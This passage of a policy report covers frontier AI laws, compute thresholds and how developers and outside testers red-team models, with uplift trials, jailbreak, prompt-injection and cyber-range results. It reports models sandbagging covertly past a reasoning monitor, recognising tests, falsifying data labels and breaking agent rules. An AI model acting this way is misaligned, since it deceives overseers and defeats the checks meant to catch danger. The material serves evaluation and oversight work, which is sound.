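The laws exclude risks from information already publicly accessible in much the same form and from lawful federal government activity. They also exclude harm to which the model did not materially contribute. In New York and Illinois, a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

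The definition leaves out some serious harms. Ten thousand small frauds would not qualify if each was a separate incident. On a plain reading, a billion-dollar cyberattack would not qualify either if a criminal directed the model at every step, because the cyberattack clause requires a lack of meaningful human oversight. The EU defines systemic risk much more broadly, including foreseeable effects on public health, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

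### Calculating training compute

A developer can estimate the operations in an ordinary training run with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights. For each token, the model performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction, and training takes about four more to calculate how to adjust that weight. The formula includes only active parameters because some models use only part of their weights for each token.

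A model with 500 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations,

which is above the state threshold and twelve times the EU one.

Trained on 30 trillion tokens, the same model would need only 9 × 10^25 operations and would fall below the state threshold. Suppose the developer then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. If this adds 2 × 10^25 operations, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model counts as frontier.

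The state laws count the computing used in both pre-training and later training, including "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. Otherwise a developer could stay below the threshold by shifting computing from pre-training to later training, which can also add dangerous abilities. California and New York also count computing that a developer "intends to use", so a developer whose planned total exceeds the threshold is a frontier developer as soon as pre-training begins.

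The state definitions do not specify how to count computing used for reinforcement learning, and the method can determine whether a model near the threshold is covered. The model first generates many attempts, at about two operations per active parameter per token, and the developer may train on only some of them. If it trains on one token in ten, training accounts for 6 of every 26 operations, or about 4.6 × 10^24 of the 2 × 10^25. Counting only that part of the reinforcement learning would bring the model's total to roughly 9.5 × 10^25, below the threshold. The laws refer to computing "for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally includes generating the attempts.

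### Distilled and fine-tuned models

Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, often by using the larger model's answers as training data. The smaller model might need only 5 × 10^24 operations of its own and still acquire much of the larger model's ability. When a developer modifies "a preceding foundation model", the state laws count the computing used to train that model. This rule clearly covers further training of the same weights, but less clearly covers a new model trained on another model's answers.

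The Commission's guidelines mention distillation as one of the techniques that make it unclear what counts as a separate model. They treat everything a provider does with a model after the main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the duties that apply to the original probably also apply to the provider's own distilled version. This reasoning does not extend to a rival that trains a model on answers collected through an API.

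California's and New York's laws count a company as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. A small firm that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model therefore seems to have no duties under these laws, even if it removes the model's safeguards.

In the EU, a company that modifies another's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Even then, its duties cover only the modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, a third is 4 × 10^25. Another company could use 3 × 10^25 operations to modify it and ordinarily have no provider duties, although that is three times the amount at which a new model is presumed to pose systemic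 risk. Retraining a model to answer dangerous requests can take far less compute.

### Open-weight models from abroad

A foreign developer that publishes its weights can come under these laws without having an office in the places where people use its model. New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, which on its face includes a copy running on a New York company's servers. The duties fall on the foreign developer because it trained the model, while the New York company only downloaded it. If the developer belongs to a larger group, its affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold.

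The EU Act applies to providers wherever they are based and counts a direct download as placing a model on the market. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Free and open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

Applying a law to a foreign developer is easier than enforcing it. The European Commission's power to restrict a model took effect in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission could stop European companies from selling services built on a foreign model, but downloaded copies would remain.

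### Models used only inside the company

In all three states, a developer must publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. Internal use does not count as deployment, and neither does giving outside testers access mainly so that they can evaluate the model.

Large frontier developers still have duties before release. Their frameworks must explain how they review risks and safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, and how they manage the risk that the model will get around human oversight. None of the laws defines "extensively". They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers can set a different reasonable schedule themselves in California, but need the state office's agreement to do so in New York.

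California lawmakers removed assessments of internally used models from SB 53's public disclosure requirements and had developers send summaries to the state instead, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. These summaries are confidential, so the public may learn nothing about a model that a company uses for months before release, or never releases. Smaller frontier developers do not have to send the summaries, but they must report critical safety incidents involving internal use.

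European coverage depends on whether the model is meant for the market. The Commission counts a model's life from the start of its main pre-training run, so a provider planning a release has to manage systemic risks well before launch. But the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the EU market, and it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that kept a model permanently for its own research would appear to fall outside these duties, however capable the model was.

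### When a modified model needs new tests

Under the state laws, a developer must publish a new transparency report before or when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. A large developer's report must also summarise the risk assessments done under its framework. The laws set no numerical test for a substantial modification, but the framework must explain how the company decides what counts as one. The framework also determines whether the company runs new tests or relies on results from the earlier version.

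In the earlier example, reinforcement learning takes the model over 10^26 operations, so the developer must publish a report when it first deploys the resulting model. Suppose the developer later connects the same model to software that lets it work unattended for days. This adds no training compute, but the model may now be able to carry out a cyberattack that it could not complete in the original tests. Under a framework that requires new tests only after additional training, this change would not trigger any. A better framework would also call for new tests when the developer gives the model new tools, weakens a safeguard or sees an unexpected jump in a capability score.

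The EU relies less on a single trigger. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks continuously, and the Commission suggests doing this more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions. Many small updates can therefore together require a new assessment, even if no single update is substantial.

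## Red teaming a model inside the company

A developer's own staff usually test a model before any outsider does, because they already have its weights, checkpoints and versions without safeguards. In the 2023 White House commitments, companies promised to do this testing before major public releases, for risks from weapons, cyberattacks, the control of physical systems, self-replication and societal harms such as bias. The promise does not cover models that stay inside the company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which staff cannot widely use the company's most capable models as coding agents until the models have been through "blocking" tests of how they behave when working on their own.

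### The threat model and the pass mark

The team starts with a threat model, a written account of who might cause harm, how they would do it and which steps a model could make easier. For biology, OpenAI separates novices who want to make a known biological agent from experts who want to design a new one, and works through three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker. For cyberattacks, it considers well-funded groups and small ones, as well as harm the model causes by acting without permission.

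The team can use a few detailed scenarios to work out where an attacker would get stuck, and so which abilities to test. Dangers outside the scenarios may then go untested, so there is reason to leave some time for open-ended exploration. The team must also decide whether one dangerous answer counts as a failure. OpenAI worries less about a single answer about biology that slips past one safeguard, because it expects an attacker to need tailored help with many steps. The same reasoning would be risky for cyberattacks, where one working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) can be enough.

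Next the team sets a threshold, the score at which it will treat the model as having the dangerous ability. OpenAI and Anthropic use different thresholds for the same virology test, the VCT. OpenAI uses 31%, roughly the score that the top fifth of 36 human experts reached. Anthropic, in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, uses the experts' average of 22.1%. A lower threshold triggers safeguards earlier but restricts some models that know less than a good specialist. The choice made no difference in 2026, because GPT-6 Astra scored 56% and Mythos Preview 57%, above both thresholds.

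Some abilities have no obvious human baseline. For three new tests of biological design, OpenAI based its thresholds largely on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to revise them.

The team also needs a rule for combining test results. Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of OpenAI's four tests of help for novices, and the company treated it as able to provide that help. A developer that hasn't decided in advance how many thresholds a model must exceed can choose the number after seeing the results, to reach the conclusion it prefers.

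### Which version to test

Developers often test a "helpful-only" version of a model, which lacks the training to refuse harmful requests. This test shows roughly what someone could get from the model after stealing the weights or defeating the safeguards. Testing the version with safeguards shows what ordinary customers can get. A developer needs both tests, because a low score on the safeguarded version could mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that it refused to answer.

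The other choice is whether to test the finished model or an earlier checkpoint. Tests on the finished model apply directly to the product, but they come close to launch, when a bad result is most disruptive. Anthropic ran its expert red teaming and uplift trials for Mythos Preview on an earlier helpful-only checkpoint, because this work takes longer than automated testing. It then used automated scores to argue that the checkpoint was about as capable as the final model. For Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic did not directly compare the two versions and said only that it expected them to be broadly similar. That expectation is weak evidence, because later training can add abilities.

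The helpful-only version isn't always the strongest either. Astra's helpful-only version scored 0.35 on one protein test, while its ordinary version scored 0.40. Anthropic's helpful-only models have also occasionally refused or underperformed. A sensible compromise is to run the cheap automated tests on every version and report the highest score, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, and to keep the expensive human trials for one well-chosen checkpoint.

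### Drawing out the model's full ability

Elicitation can mean better prompts, more attempts, more computing time, further training, or a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it work through many steps. The choice of scaffold alone can change the conclusion of a test. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model had to make code run faster, and a 200-fold speedup corresponded to about eight hours of human work. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with the standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one.

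How hard the team should try depends on the attacker in the threat model. A novice is unlikely to build a good scaffold, though somebody else may publish one. A state has the resources to build one and months after release to improve it. Anthropic gave less weight to some strong biology results for Mythos 5 partly because getting the best out of the model takes scientific expertise and skill with language models. This reasoning is fair for novices but less convincing for the threshold Anthropic was considering, which concerns well-resourced teams that could hire people with both.

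Faulty tools can also hide a model's capabilities. Anthropic found that tool errors had affected its earlier tests of Claude Opus 4.8 and published revised scores, although the differences were minor.

### Uplift trials

In an uplift trial, researchers divide participants, preferably at random, into a control group with ordinary resources and a treated group that also has the model. Everyone attempts the same task, and graders score the results without knowing which group each person was in. The researchers then compare the groups with each other and with a threshold they set beforehand.

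Anthropic gives the control group internet access because the internet is the easiest alternative for a would-be attacker. A developer could also let the control group use AI models already available to the public. The trial would then measure what the new release adds, which is useful for a release decision, but it would not show how much AI helps overall.

Human uplift trials were rare until recently. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and found one only at Anthropic, where groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The two later trials below differ considerably in scale. Anthropic ran the first on Mythos Preview. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the second, an independent trial in a real laboratory.

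| | Anthropic | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 6 people, internet only | 76 novices, internet only |
| Treated group | 12 PhD-level biologists with the model | 77 novices with models from three companies |
| Task | Write a full protocol for recovering a virus, in 16 hours | Carry out related laboratory work over eight weeks |
| Outcome measure | Critical failures, out of 18 | Share completing all three core tasks |
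| Threshold | Treated group averages fewer than 1.8 failures | A statistically significant difference |
| Result | 4.3 failures on average | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without |

Anthropic concluded that participants with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the control group, but nobody produced a complete one. This did not meet Anthropic's own threshold for a notable result. However, that threshold depends only on the average for participants with the model, not on how much better they did than the control group. A model could therefore provide a large uplift, turning hopeless protocols into mediocre ones, without meeting it. Anthropic applied its safeguards against known biological weapons anyway.

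The trials also have too few participants to measure modest differences. In the same series, people with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, worse than the 5.6 of an earlier group with the older Opus 4.5. Anthropic warns that conditions differed, because the earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days and the later groups had three. Its June 2026 chemistry trial compared seven chemists who had the model with three who did not.

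Hong and colleagues had many more participants, but their result was still inconclusive because only four people with models and five without succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three quarters, more than doubled it, or had any effect in between. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from the 6.6% success rate without models.

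The intermediate steps were more informative. People with models were ahead at 21 of 22 stages, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the control group. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success, again with a wide margin of error. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues concluded that mid-2025 models did not substantially help novices complete the work, despite doing well on written biology tests. Those models are now more than a year old, so the trial is weak evidence of how much Astra or Mythos 5.1 would help.

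Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, so many teams settle for tasks on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 10 people from non-scientific fields for written questions and 47 with programming experience for coding tasks. Trials like this can keep up with new models more easily, but they cannot show whether people could do the work in a real laboratory.

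### Attacking the safeguards

The team then tries to get past the safeguards meant to keep users from the model's dangerous abilities. Human experts can invent unfamiliar approaches and recognise when a partial answer would help an attacker. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used more than a dozen specialists in biology and two in chemical weapons defence. But experts are expensive, make few attempts and never repeat a test in exactly the same way.

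An automated attacker is a model that writes adversarial prompts. It can make thousands of attempts overnight and repeat them on each new version of the model being tested, though it tends to produce variations on methods it already has. OpenAI also uses automated attackers to train its models to resist attacks, so a high score might only mean that a model has learned to resist those particular attackers. To check for this, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed tests from an attacker it had kept out of training.

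OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyberattack jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Such comparisons can overstate a new model's improvement if the attackers developed their prompts against the old one, as OpenAI acknowledges for its fixed tests.

OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests on the model alone, which shows how much protection remains if the public product's filters fail. A thorough exercise also attacks the whole system and includes attackers who adapt to the model's replies over a long conversation. In OpenAI's version of this adaptive test, the model passes only if it resists every attempt the attacker is allowed.

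### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a team makes 300 attempts to get past a safeguard and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate p at which 300 straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099, or about 1% per attempt.

If red teamers make 300 independent attempts to break a safeguard and all of them fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the safeguard's failure rate is about 1%, or 3 divided by the number of attempts. A safeguard that fails 0.5% of the time would have a 22% chance of passing the same test without a failure.

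A rate of 0.5% sounds low, but an attacker can keep trying. Over 200 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^200 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

If a product has 100 million users and one in 100,000 wants dangerous help, 1,000 people want it. If each tries 200 times and the model fails in one of every 200 attempts on average, about 630 of them will succeed at least once. To expect fewer than one success in those 200,000 attempts, the developer needs a failure rate below one in 200,000. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about 600,000 attempts without a failure, far more than human testers can make.

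Real attempts are not independent, so the true risk can be higher or lower than a calculation that assumes independence. An attacker who finds a method that works can reuse it and share it. But the developer may close the account long before the 200th attempt, and some safeguards fail only in particular situations. OpenAI published results from tests of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or file are used to hijack the model. Attackers succeeded against Astra at least once within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5% of cases, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every scenario were equally hard and every attempt independent, 8.5% would mean about 0.6% per attempt and 69% over 200 attempts. If a few scenarios account for nearly all the successes, further attempts would add much less. Developers can help readers distinguish these cases by reporting each scenario's success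 rate after different numbers of attempts.

The same arithmetic applies to harm that no user asked for. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and found no behaviour at its highest severity level, which covers actions that are part of a broader plan against the company's wishes. Assuming that the monitor would have noticed such behaviour, the upper bound on its rate is about one in 18,000 tasks. At a million tasks a day, the result is consistent with up to 55 cases daily.

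Small tests easily miss rare behaviour. In 10,000 runs of one scenario, the outside testers Apollo Research saw Astra falsify data labels 17 times. A team that stopped after 300 runs would have had a 60% chance of missing this behaviour.

### Grading, repair and retesting

For open-ended work, someone has to judge how useful an answer would be to an attacker. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, experts score uplift from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (insight that few experts in the world could provide), and the feasibility of the resulting plan from 0 to 3. Judgments differ widely even with written definitions. Two chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Using several graders and publishing the spread of their scores makes such disagreement visible. Graders from outside the exercise are preferable, because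 people who have spent two days on a plan may overrate it.

Automated grading is faster and more consistent, but it also repeats its errors. Anthropic plans to drop a test in which models design DNA fragments to get past gene-synthesis companies' screening. Its automatic scoring could reject designs that might work and accept some that would not. OpenAI replaced part of the public grader for a software-security test after finding that it could not reliably identify the cause of a flaw.

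When the team finds a weakness, it can retrain the model or add a filter outside it. A filter is quicker to install and easier to adjust. Retraining may change other behaviour, but the protection stays with the model wherever it runs, unless someone trains it away. After either repair, the team should repeat the attacks that worked to check whether they now fail, then try new ones to check whether the repair fixed the weakness or only blocked particular wordings. OpenAI did both for Astra. It also built some tests of whether the model respects restrictions after training had finished, so the model could not have been trained on them.

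### Deciding on release

A developer can release the model, release it with stronger safeguards, limit it to selected users or hold it back. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination on risk.

Borderline results are common, and developers have sometimes erred on the side of caution. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. With this approach, an inconclusive test matters less because the company applies the safeguards anyway. The approach is less helpful at the highest thresholds, where a company might have to hold a model back.

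In June 2026, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be near but below its threshold for new kinds of biological weapon. The strongest evidence against this judgment came from an exercise in which pairs of one biologist and one AI specialist worked on a plant-disease problem. Two of the three pairs without a plant-disease specialist beat all three pairs that had one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the pairs with a specialist did slightly better. Each exercise had only five or six pairs, so neither result is strong evidence. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to the public as Claude Fable 5, with filters on advanced biology, and kept the less restricted version for vetted users.

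### How a passing result can mislead

Weak elicitation can make a capable model look safe. Astra scored 63% on one of OpenAI's tests of hands-on biological knowledge, against a mark of 80%. It lost many of its points by refusing to answer, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. The true figure lies somewhere between the two, but a reader who saw only the raw score would have thought the model was well below the mark.

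A short test has a similar effect. OpenAI asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser, with no expert guidance. The model took 29 hours to produce a working attack, so a one-day test would have recorded a failure. The browser version it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and the model needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

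Saturated tests, on which models score near the maximum, can no longer show how much more capable a new model is than the last one. Mythos Preview exceeded the best human performance on all of Anthropic's automated AI research tasks, so the company had to rely more on trends and on staff impressions, which it admits are subjective. A company can also cite saturation as a reason to set aside a bad result. A helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are reasonable, but they would have been more persuasive if the company had raised them before the model took the test.

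Models increasingly show signs of recognising that they are being tested. Developers look for these signs in the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, they appeared in 9.6% of cases for Astra and 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research found much higher rates for Astra in its own scenarios, 41% to 51%, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence either way. When OpenAI excluded the replayed tasks in which either model showed these signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is some reassurance, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its chain of thought.

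A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment shows that it can sandbag covertly but is not evidence that it did so in the real capability tests.

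Finally, a developer can change the threshold its models are tested against. In April 2026, Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons covered any model that could "significantly help" a capable team. Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already met it, and said that it would probably revise the wording. By June, the threshold required a model to be able to replace scarce, world-leading experts, and Mythos 5 fell just short. Anthropic gave notice of the change and argued that the new wording matched its original intention, but it made the change after learning that its models met the old wording when read literally.

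Anthropic also made a smaller change to the threshold for "high concern" on the DNA screening test. In June, a model reached that level if it evaded all screening methods for at least one pathogen. In September, it had to meet all the test's criteria for all ten pathogens on all methods. Anthropic pointed out an update to its virology test in the same passage, but did not point out this change.

### What a reviewer should ask to see

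Public documents seldom settle whether an exercise was sound. Brundage and colleagues note that they rarely give the exact conditions of a test or reveal whether a company softened or withheld bad results. A reviewer with access to internal records should ask for:

- the threat model and pass marks, with dates, every later change and the name of whoever approved it;
- a list of the exact model version and safeguards used in each test, and a comparison between that version and the released model;
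- the tools, prompts, computing budget and hours spent on elicitation, with scores before and after adjusting for refusals;
- the number of attacks of each kind, including the failed ones, and how success grew with repeated attempts;
- for uplift trials, the results of the control group, the size of both groups and the smallest effect that the trial could have detected;
- the graders' instructions, their individual scores and a random sample of full transcripts;
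- every test that the team dropped, replaced or called inconclusive, with the scores;
- the rate at which the model showed signs of recognising a test, and the results without those cases;
- the retests after each repair, including attacks that the developer had not used in training;
- the record of the release decision, including any objections from the people who ran the tests.

A reviewer who is short of time should first ask for the dated pass marks and the list of model versions. Without them, the reviewer cannot tell whether the released model passed, even if the developer did a great deal of testing.

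## Opening a model to outside testers

A developer's own red team knows the model best, but it shares the company's blind spots and its interest in launching on time. Outsiders bring skills the company lacks, and government testers may also have classified information about weapons programmes and foreign hackers. Customers and officials are more likely to believe a result that the company did not produce itself. But the company must give outsiders access to an unreleased product, and they may leak what they learn or report a serious problem days before launch. The terms developers and testers agree on largely determine what a test can find.

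### Access, time and the right to publish

| Access | What testers can find out | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Public app or API | What ordinary customers can get, with all filters on | Whether a refusal hides a dangerous ability |
| Version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who stole it or got past its protections | How well those protections work |
| Reasoning traces | Whether the model wrote that it recognised a test or meant to mislead | Anything the model didn't write down |
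| Weights | Whether further training brings out hidden abilities, and what happens inside the model | How the company's filters and monitoring would respond |

A thorough test combines several kinds of access. Developers have good reason to be most reluctant to share weights, because every extra copy is another chance for theft. They can instead let testers send experiments to the company's servers and receive only the results.

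Testers also need time to build tools and repeat their runs, and the developer needs time to fix the problems they find. An outside tester given only one day would have missed the browser attack that GPT-6 Astra produced in OpenAI's own tests.

Most testers of unreleased models sign a confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full report could give attackers a working method. But if the developer must approve publication, readers can't know whether it has held back worse reports. A better contract would let the developer correct errors and remove dangerous details by a fixed date, but not block the report.

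### Specialists under contract

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. OpenAI gave METR the model's reasoning traces and answered questions about the model's training that few outsiders had been able to ask. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and it disclosed in its report that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report.

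Specialists can also build tests that a developer would not have thought of or had time for. The security firm Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so specialists' difficulty ratings may not match how hard the challenges are for a model, and the unsolved Elite category may not be a safe margin.

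Developers have recently gone further and let some evaluators work inside the company as embedded assessors.

### The UK institute's hardest network

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, often tests frontier models before launch. On 1 December 2026 the institute published results for three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated computer network. The network belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, and each model had to break in and work through it without human help.

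Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In earlier networks, the institute had planted a weak route for models to find. It planted none in Zero Energy, so a model had to find a flaw that the designers and reviewers had missed.

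| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Headlines focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The medians better indicate what an attacker should expect, though the median computing cost would still deter almost nobody. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the AI Security Institute had not seen in its networks before. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish an easier network with a planted route, though the institute recorded success in only 3 of 10 attempts.

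Several conditions limit what follows from the result:

- The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, as the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) makes clear. The result is therefore about what the models can do, and not about what a member of the public could get from them.
- The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. Nobody learned whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access once defenders responded.
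- A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute intended. They had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), this means fewer ways in but also less to find a way through.

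Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that the institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That fairly describes the models' general ability, because more time or better tools could only have helped them. It is a less accurate description of their ability to break in from outside, because the configuration error made that task easier. The next version of the network will test the two starting points separately.

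The error also matters for OpenAI's own risk rating. OpenAI puts a model in its top cyber category, "Critical", if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish. The institute believes its results support the rating, mainly under the second criterion. The results are strong evidence that the attacks were new, but weaker evidence that the models can carry out the start of an attack, because they didn't have to gain the first foothold.

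According to Constantin, the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before the model's release. OpenAI published the system card on 17 November. Four days was long enough for this test, but too short for a task that would take the model a week. The schedule also left OpenAI little time to act on a surprising result. OpenAI told The Guardian that it launched the model with tighter safeguards for high-risk cybersecurity requests and extra vetting for anyone who wants broader access.

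Outside testing can itself be dangerous. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that the models that got into real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, including Google's, mostly used basic means such as exposed credentials. The AI Security Institute has published an incident report about unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent in one of its cyber tests, and in October it described security changes to its evaluations. A developer that gives testers a version without safeguards should therefore carefully inspect their containment.

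### Public competitions and bug bounties

A competition tests models in less depth than a small team can, but it involves many more people. Anyone can enter, organisers pay for successful attacks, and thousands of participants try ideas that a small team would never reach. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes the largest competition with published results, which ran in spring 2025 on a platform operated by the security company Gray Swan. Participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 AI models acting as agents in 44 realistic scenarios, and more than 60,000 attacks made a model break its rules.

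About 3.3% of attacks succeeded, but this figure does not measure any model's failure rate, because competitors abandon what fails, copy what works and concentrate on the most rewarding targets. Most of the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts, which matters more for safety. The models tested are now old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

In a bug bounty, a company pays for each flaw that meets a definition it has published. Anthropic used one to test a prototype set of filters meant to block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues report in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, with up to $15,000 on offer. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets the model to answer all of a set of forbidden questions. But the prototype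 also blocked many harmless requests. Anthropic then opened a more usable version to the public for a week in February 2025. Of the 339 participants, four got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid out $55,000.

An unclaimed prize can make a model look more secure than it is. The filters that nobody broke were too strict to sell, and testers broke the version closer to a real product in less than a week. Bounties also attract people who want money or recognition, whereas a state that found a jailbreak would probably keep it secret, as would a criminal who could earn more by using it.

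Entrants in either kind of contest usually see only the model's replies. Organisers can't easily give thousands of strangers the model's reasoning traces or a version without safeguards, so these contests are much better suited to testing safeguards than to measuring dangerous abilities.

### One developer testing another's model

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models and published the results together on 27 August. Each gave the other API access and relaxed some of its own external filters so that the tests could run. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

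Both companies published findings unflattering to themselves. Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models, although it found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to cooperate with simulated misuse. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions, whereas OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Neither pattern is safer in every respect, and each company might have overlooked the pattern in its own models because it had developed its tests around them.

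Few other outsiders can match rival developers' expertise, computing power and ready-made tests. But rivals also have an interest in each other's failures, and their access depends on goodwill. Wired reported on 1 August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over a breach of its commercial terms, but had promised to keep access open for safety evaluations. The exercise covered only models that were already public, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the results came out. Such testing can improve the next model, but it could not have prevented any of these releases.

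### Access for the US government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models before release under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access since 2024, and many other leading developers have since agreed to do so, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The institute argues that these agreements already give the administration what it needs without coercive power.

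President Trump added a second route on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets out the following process:

1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
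3. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can repair their systems early.

The 30-day period runs up to the release to trusted partners, although many reports describe it as a review before public release. The public may therefore have to wait considerably longer than 30 days. The threshold depends entirely on cyber ability, so it would not cover a model that was dangerous only in biology.

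An earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days. Some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump called off a signing ceremony in May because he feared the draft would make the United States lose its lead over China. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that nobody has explained what happens if the government has not finished after the shorter period of 30 days, or if it and the developer disagree about a flaw. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the agencies responsible for setting up the tests, has lost a third of its staff under this administration.

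### The export-control episode

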